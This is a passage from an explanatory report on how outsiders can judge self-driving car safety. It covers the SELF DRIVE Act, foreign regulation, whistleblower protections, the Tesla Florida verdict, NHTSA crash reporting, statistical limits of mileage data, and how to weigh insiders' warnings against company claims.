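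It is less clear whether California could still take unsafe robotaxis off its roads, as it did with Cruise. Sidley points out that the ban on state rules covers selling cars and introducing them into commerce, which may leave states free to revoke the licence of a service that is already running. Under the substitute, states keep authority over how vehicles operate, but only where this is "unrelated to the design, construction, or performance" of the driving system. California barred Waymo from its freeways because of how the cars behaved near construction zones, which seems to be a matter of performance. A company facing such a ban could reasonably argue in court that the state lacked the authority to impose it, and its cars might still be driving while the judge decided.

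### What did critics and sponsors say?

Brooks (2026), who runs the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, testified to the subcommittee about the January draft. He compared a safety case to a quiz that manufacturers "write themselves, grade themselves, and never have to turn in". The last part is slightly unfair, because NHTSA could demand the document, as he acknowledged elsewhere. But his main complaint also applies to the later versions. A company could lawfully put cars on the road with a poor safety case, and the government might not find out until it had a reason to ask.

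Brooks also objected that the bill ignores driver assistance. It covers only Levels 3 to 5, so Tesla would need a safety case for the Cybercab but could keep selling Full Self-Driving (Supervised) without one. He said Level 2 systems have been involved in far more deaths and injuries over the past decade than all the higher levels combined. The bill would therefore leave out the systems involved in most of the harm so far. These totals don't show that Level 2 systems are more dangerous per mile, because many more cars have them.

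Some of his other objections seem to have had an effect. He warned that the January draft would override state powers over traffic law, insurance and registration, and the bill that Latta introduced a few weeks later expressly preserved them.

Latta answered critics by saying that the United States has no federal framework for self-driving cars. He said Congress had to "prioritize safety, transparency and innovation" as the technology advanced, according to Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*. He called the bill's structure "the most nimble and narrowly targeted way" to regulate the cars, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports that Tesla, Honda and an industry group that represents Waymo supported the bill, while unions resisted it.

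Latta is right that a safety case NHTSA can demand is better than none. In a state with few rules of its own, the bill would probably improve safety. California, however, would give up some of its power to keep a system off the road, and in return NHTSA could request a safety case but wouldn't have to read it. The exchange would be much fairer if NHTSA had to review each company's first safety case before the cars carried passengers.

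The bill has not become law. Debbie Dingell, a Democrat who wrote the draft with Latta, withdrew her sponsorship and voted against it on 10 February. But the subcommittee sent it to the full committee by 12 votes to 11, the last action listed in Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). In June the committee still had no bipartisan agreement, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026).

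Supporters hoped to attach the bill to a large highway bill, which already had a safety case rule for driverless trucks. Truck makers would have to show that their vehicles drive at least as safely as human-driven ones, a clearer test than the one in Latta's bill. But the full House never voted on the highway bill. According to Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026), Congress was likely to extend the existing highway law and leave the rest to the new Congress, which convenes on 3 January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then expire, so someone would have to reintroduce the SELF DRIVE Act.

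### How do other places do it?

Some governments require companies to get permission before using an automated driving system. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety operator, testing without one and commercial service. In 2025 it proposed requiring a safety case as part of the application. Officials can therefore refuse a permit before the cars carry passengers.

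Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle needs the Secretary of State's authorisation to be classed as self-driving. The safety principles for authorisation aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Act also makes it a crime for a company to misstate or withhold safety information in certain circumstances. This could help an engineer in an argument with her managers, because they would have a personal reason to include her findings. The government says it expects to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

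Many countries outside the United States use United Nations vehicle regulations. UN Regulation No. 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. The manufacturer gives an approval authority a description of the system and its safety concept, and the authority audits how the company manages safety. The manufacturer can keep the detailed analysis but must let the authority inspect it. UN drafters have since written a broader regulation for automated driving, based on a safety case.

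| | Who decides before release? | What does the public get? |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law now | The manufacturer | Recalls, and documents from investigations |
| SELF DRIVE Act | The manufacturer, with a safety case NHTSA can request | Crash data with confidential parts removed |
| California | The Department of Motor Vehicles | Permit decisions and some reports |
| Britain, once the Act is fully in force | The Secretary of State | Authorisation decisions and yearly reports on how the cars perform |
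| UN Regulation No. 157 | A national approval authority | The approval, but not the detailed analysis |

None of these systems lets a passenger see the whole safety case. In Britain, a passenger would at least know that an official had seen evidence and agreed to let the cars drive. That offers some reassurance if the official was competent and the company was candid, but Cruise was not candid when it told regulators about its crash.

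### Can a regulator read it all?

The review of Google DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months. If ten robotaxi companies each released a new software version every month and NHTSA reviewed every safety case as thoroughly, it would have 120 cases a year. That would take 480 person-months, or 40 full-time reviewers. If NHTSA instead reviewed each company's full case once a year and spent one person-week on each of the other 110 updates, it would need about 65 person-months, or five to six full-time reviewers.

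That is a realistic size for a government team, but NHTSA already struggles to keep up, and a right to request safety cases doesn't help if its staff have no time to read them. Lawmakers from both parties have called the agency too slow to write national rules for the cars, according to *Lawmakers want driverless vehicle rules in transportation bill* (2025), from Rep. Kevin Mullin's office. Brooks considers its handling of defects "oftentimes incredibly slow and ineffective".

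NHTSA's investigations of Tesla illustrate what reaches the public. The agency usually publishes a summary when it opens an investigation, and it often publishes the questions it sends to the company. In October 2025 it began examining about 2.9 million Teslas after 58 reports of cars breaking traffic laws while using Full Self-Driving, for example by driving through red lights. That investigation continued into 2026. In another investigation, about fog and sun glare, NHTSA wrote that Tesla's software might not properly warn drivers when poor visibility impaired the cameras.

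These summaries are valuable because they come from people who can demand the company's records, but they are incomplete because the company's answers can stay confidential. An open investigation means the agency has found something worth checking, and it can last for years while the cars stay on the road.

### What happens if an engineer goes to the government?

The engineer can report a problem to NHTSA without waiting for the agency to ask about it. Since 2015, federal law has allowed the agency to reward employees and contractors of vehicle manufacturers, parts suppliers and dealers for reporting serious safety problems. If the information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, NHTSA can pay the whistleblower between 10% and 30% of the money it collects. The law also protects the whistleblower's identity in most circumstances.

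If the company has an internal reporting channel that protects staff from retaliation, a whistleblower normally has to use it first to qualify for an award. Exceptions apply, for example, if she reasonably believes the company would retaliate or already knows about the problem. The rule gives managers a chance to fix a fault quickly, but executives may also know who complained before the government does.

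A separate law forbids these companies from firing or punishing employees for reporting a defect or a violation. An employee who is punished has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the company to give the job back and pay lost wages. Until it does, a fired employee may have to live without a salary.

NHTSA made its first whistleblower award in 2021. Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai, had told the agency in 2016 that Hyundai and its sister company Kia were mishandling an engine fault. NHTSA concluded that the companies had been too slow to recall 1.6 million vehicles, and in 2020 they agreed to penalties of $210 million. They had to pay $81 million of that in cash at once. Kim received more than $24 million, about 30% of the cash payment, which was the maximum share allowed. Hyundai had dismissed him soon after he went to the authorities, accusing him of leaking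 trade secrets.

Kim's case shows that the programme can work on a large scale, but he waited five years for the money. His report also had a strong legal basis, because manufacturers must recall defective cars promptly and these two hadn't. If NHTSA investigated a different tip and found no violation, the whistleblower would receive nothing, and the public might never learn that anyone had complained.

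### What if the danger breaks no rule?

The engineer with the near-miss recordings can report a defect. She would have more trouble reporting that the company hadn't tested the car enough at night, because releasing a barely tested system wouldn't break any rule. The law against retaliation might not protect her either, because it covers reports of defects and violations.

Robbie Miller wanted a second operator in each of Uber's test cars. Because no federal vehicle standard required one, he would have had little chance of a whistleblower award if he had sent his email to NHTSA, though the agency might have taken an interest.

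The SELF DRIVE Act could narrow this gap a little. If companies had to explain in a safety case how their cars detect pedestrians at night, an engineer could report that the explanation was false or missing. She would still have difficulty making a report if the company had disclosed the weak evidence in its safety case and decided it was good enough.

Employees may also have signed confidentiality agreements. These generally can't stop them from reporting a suspected violation to the government, but can make it risky to talk to a reporter or a safety researcher. An engineer worried about something that breaks no rule may therefore have no official who will act on her concern and no safe way to tell anyone else. If she later has a dispute with her employer, an arbitration agreement can keep it out of open court, so the public may not hear about her warning even if she wins.

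### What protection do AI laboratory staff have?

California partly closed this gap for AI laboratories with a law called SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It protects employees responsible for managing the most serious safety risks when they report concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, but they don't need to show that the company has broken a law. Their employer can't use a contract to stop them from reporting.

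The largest developers must also let these employees report problems anonymously inside the company. They must give the person who made the report monthly updates and, in most cases, inform the company's officers and directors every quarter. Before the Challenger launch, senior people never heard of an objection. A rule like this makes that less likely, though quarterly reports would be too slow for a launch the next morning.

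Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk means, roughly, that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law also limits which kinds of incident count. A researcher's concern that a model may help someone build a biological weapon could qualify, but a concern that it gives dangerous advice to individual patients probably couldn't. SB 53 doesn't help an engineer at a robotaxi company, because her company isn't developing the kind of model the law covers and its cars usually endanger a few people at a time.

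Congress may also replace parts of the state law. A federal package would replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to a congressional office cited in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The safety bill in that package would require incident reports and outside reviews, which could give the public more information. The bill had not had a hearing by September. Employees have reason to check whether the final version keeps their protections.

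### What did the Florida trial bring out?

In a lawsuit, the injured person can demand documents and question employees under oath before the trial, a process called discovery. This can uncover material that a company would never publish, and a jury may then hear it in open court.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in the Florida Keys when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. It ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技.

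The most revealing evidence concerned data from the car. Tesla had said it couldn't find some of the detailed crash records, the Washington Post reported after the trial. An expert working for the plaintiffs recovered data from the car's computer and found that the car had sent the records to Tesla within minutes of the crash. Tesla then found them on its own servers. Its lawyers admitted that the company had handled the data clumsily but denied that it had hidden anything on purpose.

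Whichever explanation is right, nobody outside Tesla would have known these records existed if the families hadn't sued and paid for an expert. This should make outsiders more cautious when a company says it has no data on a crash. The case doesn't show that Tesla's engineers had warned the company about this danger.

The plaintiffs argue that the jury heard enough evidence to find that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot and that defects in the car contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla blames McGee's recklessness. Tesla and McGee could both have contributed to the crash, and the jury assigned most of the responsibility to McGee.

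Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and on 9 November 2026 was still asking it to throw out the whole verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to cancel the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court applied that limit to Tesla's $43 million share of the compensation, the punitive damages would fall to about $129 million and the total to about $172 million.

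Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce say the $243 million verdict against Tesla could discourage innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability encourages companies to make better and safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both groups have an interest in the outcome. The lawyers have the better argument when a company knew of a danger and could have reduced it cheaply, because a large penalty gives executives a reason to listen to the engineer who found it. The business groups' worry is more serious if juries punish companies for crashes that no reasonable precaution would have prevented.

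### Why do most cases reveal less?

Discovery in the Florida case was thorough but slow. The jury reached its verdict more than six years after the crash, and by then Tesla had changed its software many times. A passenger deciding whether to ride in a Cybercab can learn something from the case about how Tesla handled crash data, but little about how well the Cybercab drives.

Plaintiffs may also struggle to get documents. In another Florida case, about underbody impact tests and not Autopilot, a family accuses Tesla of repeatedly refusing to hand over records. The family has asked the judge to punish Tesla by deciding the case against the company, according to Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*. Even when a company hands over records, a judge can order the plaintiffs' lawyers to keep them secret.

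Some injured people may never reach a court. Brooks warned that the SELF DRIVE Act would let companies put mandatory arbitration clauses in their contracts with customers. An arbitrator then decides the dispute, usually in private and with much less discovery. A passenger who taps "agree" in a robotaxi app could give up the right to a public trial. A pedestrian hit by the same car hasn't agreed to arbitration, so her lawsuit is more likely to reveal what the company knew.

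Most often, though, the evidence stays private because the two sides settle. In 2018 Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died when his Tesla, running on Autopilot, hit a highway barrier in California. His family sued, and Tesla settled on undisclosed terms in April 2024, just as the trial was due to begin. Settling can be right for a grieving family, who get paid without waiting years for an appeal. But the company is also paying to avoid a public trial, and it has the most reason to do so when its own documents are most damaging.

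The Florida plaintiffs offered to settle for $60 million before trial, and Tesla refused. If Tesla had accepted, it would have avoided a $243 million verdict, and the public would probably never have heard about the missing data.

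## What can crash statistics tell an outsider?

Anyone can download a list of crashes involving automated cars from NHTSA's website, though a passenger can't read a robotaxi company's safety case. Some companies also publish their own safety statistics. These figures can show how a company's cars have driven so far, if the reader knows who counted the crashes and what the counts were compared with. They are much less useful for judging an engineer's warning about a rare danger.

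### What do companies have to report?

NHTSA has collected crash reports since 2021 under a Standing General Order. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It requires the manufacturers and operators named in an attached list to report certain crashes on public roads if the driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

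| What happened in the crash | Driver assistance (Level 2) | Automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle needed towing | No report | Report within five days |
| Only property damage, over $1,000 | No report | Report the following month |
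| Only property damage, $1,000 or less | No report | Report the following month if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

The 2025 amendment relaxed several rules. Companies previously had one day to report a death, a hospital visit or a collision with a pedestrian, and they had to report every crash of an automated driving system, however minor. They also had to report driver-assistance crashes in which a car was only towed. NHTSA explains in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that its staff often didn't follow up for several days anyway, and that most companies contacted it immediately about the most notable crashes. The longer deadline therefore probably does little harm. Dropping the tow-only crashes does more harm, because a crash can wreck a car without setting off an airbag.

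The order defines a crash as a physical impact, so the data would not include the engineer's recordings of near misses or an injury caused by a car braking hard for no reason. Hively describes a TechCrunch report that dozens of Waymo and Zoox test drivers were hurt in 2025, most often by sudden stops. In May 2026 the agency declined to require reports of near misses because doing so would add to companies' workload (*NHTSA's Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026).

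Companies are also only required to report the crashes they learn about. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio involving its BlueCruise driver assistance from a social media post two weeks later. It learned of another death, in Philadelphia, after a month, when federal investigators called. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) cited both cases when it asked NHTSA to make companies look for crashes if their cars can send them the data. Without such a rule, a carmaker that collects more data may appear to have more crashes than one that collects less.

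### What do they leave out?

A company can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a crash report confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. An outsider needs the version to compare one software release with the next, and the written account to work out whose mistake caused the crash.

Electrek found that Tesla withholds all three on virtually every driver-assistance report, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of their written accounts. Tesla used to withhold all three for its robotaxi crashes too, but in May 2026 it released the written accounts of all 17. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* concludes that the driving system wasn't at fault in most of them. At least two happened while a person was driving the car remotely, according to Engadget's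 *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Anyone who had only counted the crashes would probably have blamed the software for those two, so the secrecy may have hurt Tesla's reputation.

Secrecy can also leave local officials uninformed. 404 Media found that after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in 2023, San Francisco's transport officials didn't know the details of another collision between a Cruise car and a pedestrian, because the report NHTSA released was redacted.

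The most important missing figure is mileage. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* says that companies don't have to tell the agency how many cars they run or how far those cars drive. Suppose one company reports 50 crashes and its cars drove 50 million miles, while another reports ten and its cars drove two million. The first looks worse by crash count, but it had one crash per million miles and the second had five.

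In the same May notice, NHTSA called the order an "early-warning mechanism" for finding defects. A warning system can reasonably leave out mileage, because a single strange crash can justify an investigation. But the order is also the only national source of crash data on self-driving cars, so researchers have to use it to compare companies. NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged for now, though it plans to turn it into a permanent regulation and may reconsider these choices then.

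### How many miles would be enough?

Even if an outsider knows the mileage, a fleet must drive a great many miles before the outsider can conclude anything about deaths. Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without killing anyone, and that human driving causes *F* deaths per mile. If the fleet were as dangerous as human drivers, its chance of driving one mile without a death would be 1 − *F*, and its chance of driving all *n* miles without one would be (1 − *F*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*Fn*) because *F* is tiny.

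Someone who wants to be 95% confident that the fleet is safer than human drivers needs that chance to be no more than 5%. For any level of confidence *C*, this gives:

*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *F*

In their 2016 RAND study, Kalra and Paddock used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0, and 3.0 divided by 0.0000000109 is about 275 million miles. At the higher death rate that Koopman and Widen used, one per 74 million miles, the answer is about 222 million miles.

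Both figures assume that nobody dies. If the fleet killed one person, it would have to drive about 435 million miles to give the same confidence, based on RAND's fatality rate, even though that would be a much better record than human drivers have.

Minor crashes are much more common, so comparing a fleet with human drivers on them takes far fewer miles. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* reports that human drivers in four cities had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. By the same formula, a fleet that drove about 740,000 miles without such a crash would show with 95% confidence that it crashes less often than those drivers. At ten million miles a month, a fleet would cover that distance in just over two days but would need more than two years to reach 275 million miles.

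The formula also works only if the same system drove all the miles. If the company updates its software every month, each version drives only ten million miles. A version as dangerous as human drivers would have a 90% chance of going that month without a death, and even a version five times as dangerous would have a 58% chance. A month without a death is therefore very weak evidence that the version is safe.

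Miles driven on earlier versions are still some evidence about the current one, because an update usually changes only part of the software. The engineers know which part they changed and can judge how much of the old evidence still applies. An outsider who treats all the miles as one record has to assume that no update made the cars worse, but Tesla's former labellers said that some updates did.

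### How good is Waymo's record?

The strongest outside evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. They found that, per mile, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police.

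The researchers spent most of their effort making the comparison fair. A robotaxi company had to report a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, but a human driver would never call the police about that. The researchers took the reports that companies had sent NHTSA between 2021 and 2024, removed duplicates, and discarded about a quarter of the incidents because a person was driving, the car wasn't on a public road or no real crash had happened. They then read the written accounts of the remaining 736 crashes and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them.

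According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), 64 of those crashes involved Waymo cars with nobody driving, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, who drove 222 billion miles in the same places over the same period. With only 64 crashes, luck could have moved Waymo's rate up or down by roughly a quarter, but even 1.6 would be far below the human rate. Waymo would have needed about 200 such crashes to match human drivers, so the researchers' judgement calls are unlikely to explain the gap either.

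Another problem with the comparison probably makes Waymo look worse relative to human drivers. People report only around half of all crashes to the police, so the true human rate is higher than 4.06. Robotaxi companies are more likely to report the crashes they're required to, because they risk large fines if they don't.

IIHS is independent of Waymo, but its study depended on Waymo's help. Companies wrote the crash reports, and Waymo volunteered its mileage. If Waymo had exaggerated the mileage, its crash rate would look too low, but Waymo would have had to claim about three times the real distance to hide a crash rate as high as human drivers'. The researchers counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and ten for Zoox, but they couldn't calculate a rate for either company because neither had published its driverless miles.

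The results also varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but Waymo had driven relatively little there. San Francisco's figure may partly reflect inconsistencies about which crashes count as reportable to the police (Streetsblog USA, 2026).

Waymo's own results are better. Over 56.7 million miles, Waymo reports 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or worse injuries than human drivers, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. By September 2026 it was claiming 94% fewer serious-injury crashes, according to Hively. Waymo holds the data and its employees help write the research, but it works with outside researchers and publishes in peer-reviewed journals. IIHS's finding of 81% fewer injury crashes makes Waymo's claims more believable.

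If the company in the opening example had a similar record with pedestrians, its engineer could no longer argue that its cars were generally worse than people at avoiding them, but she could still be right about pedestrians at night.

Neither study shows how often Waymo's cars kill people compared with human drivers. At RAND's rate, human drivers would have caused about 0.5 deaths over IIHS's 50 million miles, so a fleet with no deaths and a fleet with one could easily be equally safe. Crash figures also leave out cases where Waymo cars blocked ambulances or drove past stopped school buses without hitting anything.

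David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the results show that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". He added that the current reporting system couldn't keep track of a large expansion. His researchers had to read hundreds of accounts by hand, which will soon be impractical. In a letter to NHTSA that April, IIHS (2026) asked the agency to make companies report monthly mileage for each location and to stop them from withholding entire crash accounts.

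### What was wrong with Tesla's figures?

From July 2025, Tesla's leaders claimed that a car using Full Self-Driving (FSD) was ten times safer than a human driver. Reuters (2026) asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review the method behind the claim. Ten said the results amounted to misleading marketing.

The largest error came from comparing different kinds of crash. For its own cars, Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag deployed, but for other cars it used federal figures for all crashes in which a vehicle was towed away. Suppose Teslas and other cars each have 10 airbag crashes and 30 tow-aways over the same distance. Their records are identical, but comparing Tesla's 10 airbag crashes with the other cars' 30 tow-aways makes Teslas look three times safer.

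The real error was about that large. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, repeated the comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes for both groups. By that measure, Teslas using FSD or Autopilot went about three times as far between crashes as other cars, rather than ten times. The federal data already included airbag crashes, so Tesla could have made this comparison itself.

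Benedetti warned that even the threefold figure doesn't show FSD to be three times safer, because Tesla's method had other flaws:

- Teslas are 4.1 years old on average, while the average US vehicle is 12.8. Newer cars of every make are more likely to have features such as automatic emergency braking, so they would probably crash less even without FSD.
- Tesla counted a crash only if FSD was on at the time or had been switched off less than five seconds earlier. NHTSA uses 30 seconds. If FSD steered towards a barrier and the driver took over but crashed six seconds later, Tesla would leave the crash out.
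- The figures included Autopilot, which drivers use mainly on highways, where cars cover long distances with few crashes.
- A severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it. Tesla's own safety report admits that damage or a poor connection can stop it from recording some events, according to Senator Markey's office.

Tesla revised its method in November 2025 and removed Autopilot from the figures. It now claims that FSD is seven times safer than the average driver, meaning it has about 85% fewer crashes. But when Reuters published its investigation in May 2026, Tesla was still comparing airbag crashes with tow-aways. If that inflates the new figure by the same factor of three, FSD would be a little over twice as safe as the average driver, before adjusting for newer cars and easier roads.

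Tesla's 85% matches Waymo's figure for serious injuries, but a passenger can't conclude from this that the companies have equally good records, because they make different comparisons. Waymo compares its driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities and accounts for the types of road they use. Tesla compares cars that have a human driver with a much older national fleet. It doesn't submit its results for peer review, and it keeps the underlying crash data secret.

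These errors don't prove that FSD is dangerous. It may well help some drivers avoid crashes, but Tesla's figures can't show how much. Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) found that Tesla presented the figures to regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands while seeking approval for FSD in Europe. In the United States, NHTSA referred Reuters' questions about the claims to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising. The Commission declined to comment on the claims and has taken no enforcement action against Tesla.

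Tesla's critics can make the opposite mistake. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) puts the robotaxis' crash rate at 3.5, four or nearly nine times that of human drivers, depending on which human figure it uses. The highest estimate relies on a national average of one crash every 500,000 miles. But robotaxi companies have to report minor knocks that most drivers wouldn't report, and IIHS judged only 22% of reported robotaxi crashes serious enough for a police report. If the same share applied to Tesla's crashes and the 500,000-mile figure covers only police-reported ones, "nearly nine times" would fall to about twice. Even that estimate would be uncertain because it is based on so few crashes.

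### Why a supervised record doesn't transfer

FSD's crash record measures the software and the driver together, because the driver is supposed to catch the software's mistakes. Even perfect statistics wouldn't show how FSD would drive by itself.

Suppose one company's software makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and drivers catch 99% of these mistakes, so its cars crash once every million miles. Another company's software makes such a mistake every 1,000 miles, but its drivers are more alert and catch 99.9%, so its cars also crash once every million miles. Despite the identical crash rates, without drivers the first system would crash every 10,000 miles and the second every 1,000.

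Drivers also choose when to use FSD. Many people turn driver assistance off when traffic gets complicated, and drivers use FSD mostly on highways, according to Tesla's data. A robotaxi can't hand difficult junctions to its passenger, so its record would include situations that are largely missing from FSD's.

To estimate how safely FSD would drive on its own, a researcher would need to know how often and where drivers took over, and what would have happened if they hadn't. Some takeovers are unnecessary, so counting every one as a crash would make the software look worse than it is. Tesla collects much of this information, but outsiders can't examine it.

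The same caution applies to robotaxis with a safety operator on board. IIHS calculated Waymo's crash rate from the company's 64 driverless crashes and left out 25 that happened under supervision.

### Which disputes can the numbers settle?

The engineer and her executives could use crash reports and mileage to settle a disagreement about whether their cars had crashed less often than human drivers. Outsiders could make the same comparison without reading the safety case, as IIHS did for Waymo. The comparison is useful because a company would struggle to defend cars that had crashed far more often than human drivers.

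But her warning was about one situation. Suppose the fault she found causes one collision every ten million miles, and the fleet otherwise has the crash rate IIHS calculated for Waymo. Over ten million miles, the cars would have about 13.8 reportable crashes instead of 12.8, while human drivers would have about 41. The company could still announce that its cars crash 66% less often than people, instead of 68%. An outsider would hardly notice the difference, even if each extra collision killed a pedestrian.

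Her recordings, and tests that recreate the situation hundreds of times, would be much better evidence about the fault than another year of crash statistics.

Past crashes are also a poor guide to how the cars will perform after the company changes them or in new places. IIHS's data ended in December 2024, so no one could have used it to foresee that Waymo cars would enter a closed freeway construction area almost two years later. Waymo was operating in 11 metropolitan areas by May 2026, and IIHS had studied four. A passenger in one of the other seven can't tell whether to expect a result like Phoenix's or one like San Francisco's without knowing why the two differed. A difference in how the police record crashes would hardly matter to the passenger, but if the reason was steep streets or crowded crossings, the passenger would need to know how the company had tested its cars on similar ones.

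## How should an outsider weigh insiders' warnings against a company's assurances?

Crash statistics are too coarse to reveal a rare danger, so a passenger deciding whether to ride in a robotaxi has to rely partly on what people say. Executives say the cars are safe, and sometimes an employee says they aren't. A passenger who has heard neither may assume that the company would have stopped if something were badly wrong.

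### The argument from continued operation

That assumption has four premises:

1. If the system were seriously dangerous, the company's engineers would notice.
2. They would say so.
3. Their warning would reach the leaders.
4. The leaders would stop the system.

The system is still running, so it is probably safe.

Engineers notice a lot, but no published warning from inside Uber or Cruise predicted the software faults behind those companies' worst crashes. Employees who notice a problem may also not report it. Most of those in Milliken and colleagues' study had kept quiet about a problem at work, though it was seldom one that could kill somebody. Even when engineers do object, the people who can stop a project may not find out. The officials who could have stopped the Challenger launch never heard that the engineers had objected to it.

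The evidence weakens the fourth premise most. Uber's executives and Elon Musk received warnings and carried on, and Cruise's leaders took only a partial precaution. Leaders have halted systems when they could see the evidence for themselves, but no published account clearly shows leaders who wanted to continue but deferred to their engineers. However, reporters can write about warnings that executives ignored but not warnings that nobody gave, so insiders' silence may matter more than the public record suggests.

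### The argument in numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose each of the first three premises holds 80% of the time. A warning about a serious danger then reaches the leaders about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The leaders stop about half of all unsafe systems if they act on every warning that reaches them, and about one in ten if they act on only one warning in five.

The passenger starts with a 30% chance that the system is unsafe, meaning that an impartial reviewer with all the evidence would take it off the road. Safe systems sometimes stop too, for example because the money runs out, so a safe one has a 95% chance of still running. If leaders would stop an unsafe system half the time, the chance that a running system is unsafe is:

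(0.30 × 0.50) / (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.150 / 0.815 ≈ 18%

If they would stop it only one time in ten, it is:

(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.270 / 0.935 ≈ 29%

In the second case, the fact that the cars are still running tells him almost nothing.

Then a newspaper publishes an employee's warning. Some employees raise alarms even when nothing is wrong, so the passenger has to consider how much more often warnings leak from unsafe programmes than from safe ones. If they leak from 40% of unsafe programmes and 20% of safe ones, a leak doubles the odds that this programme is unsafe.

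| | Leaders stop half of unsafe systems | Leaders stop one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 30% | 30% |
| The system is still running | 18% | 29% |
| It is running and a warning has leaked | 31% | 45% |
| It is running and no warning has leaked | 14% | 23% |

The starting estimate matters as much as any later step. Someone who starts at 5%, perhaps because independent researchers have found a good crash record, would reach only about 9% after the leak, even if leaders stop one unsafe system in ten.

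The passenger also shouldn't feel much more reassured with each month that the service continues. Leaders who dismissed the engineer's recordings in January will probably dismiss them again in February. The cars' growing mileage is separate evidence and doesn't show whether the leaders listen.

### What could each witness have seen?

According to Basenor's *Report Questions Tesla's FSD Safety Data Claims* (2026), the journalist Fred Lambert wasn't surprised that Tesla's video labellers distrust Full Self-Driving (FSD), because the labellers see failures picked for review. That selection is a good reason to discount their impression of how often FSD fails.

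The labellers didn't need to see a representative sample of driving to know how their managers responded to problems, so the lack of one is a much weaker reason to discount what they said about those managers. Five former employees told Reuters that the clips regularly showed speeding, which engineers and people above them treated as a low priority. One labeller had seen a car doing 60 mph in a 25 mph zone. Four said managers often started projects in response to news reports or social media posts. In one case, a video had shown sunlight reflecting off a passenger's watch, blinding a camera and shutting FSD down. If these accounts are accurate, bad publicity sometimes prompted action when internal reports hadn't, which bears directly on whether leaders listen.

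A veteran engineer who spoke to Reuters also rejected Tesla's safety claims. The engineer had reviewed the company's crash data for years, so selected clips can't explain that opinion. But Reuters published no figures from the engineer, so readers have to take the judgement on trust.

Former employees can speak more freely than current ones, but some have a grievance or work for a competitor, and Javier Medrano may have both motives. Others still own shares in the company and would lose money if people believed a warning. Outsiders often can't discover these motives, but they can identify claims that don't depend on the speaker's judgement. Richman quotes Medrano as alleging "severe, systemic safety oversight defects", which an angry ex-manager could say about a well-run programme. Medrano also claims that he was the only manager for 38 operators, which staffing records could prove or disprove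 whatever he feels about Tesla.

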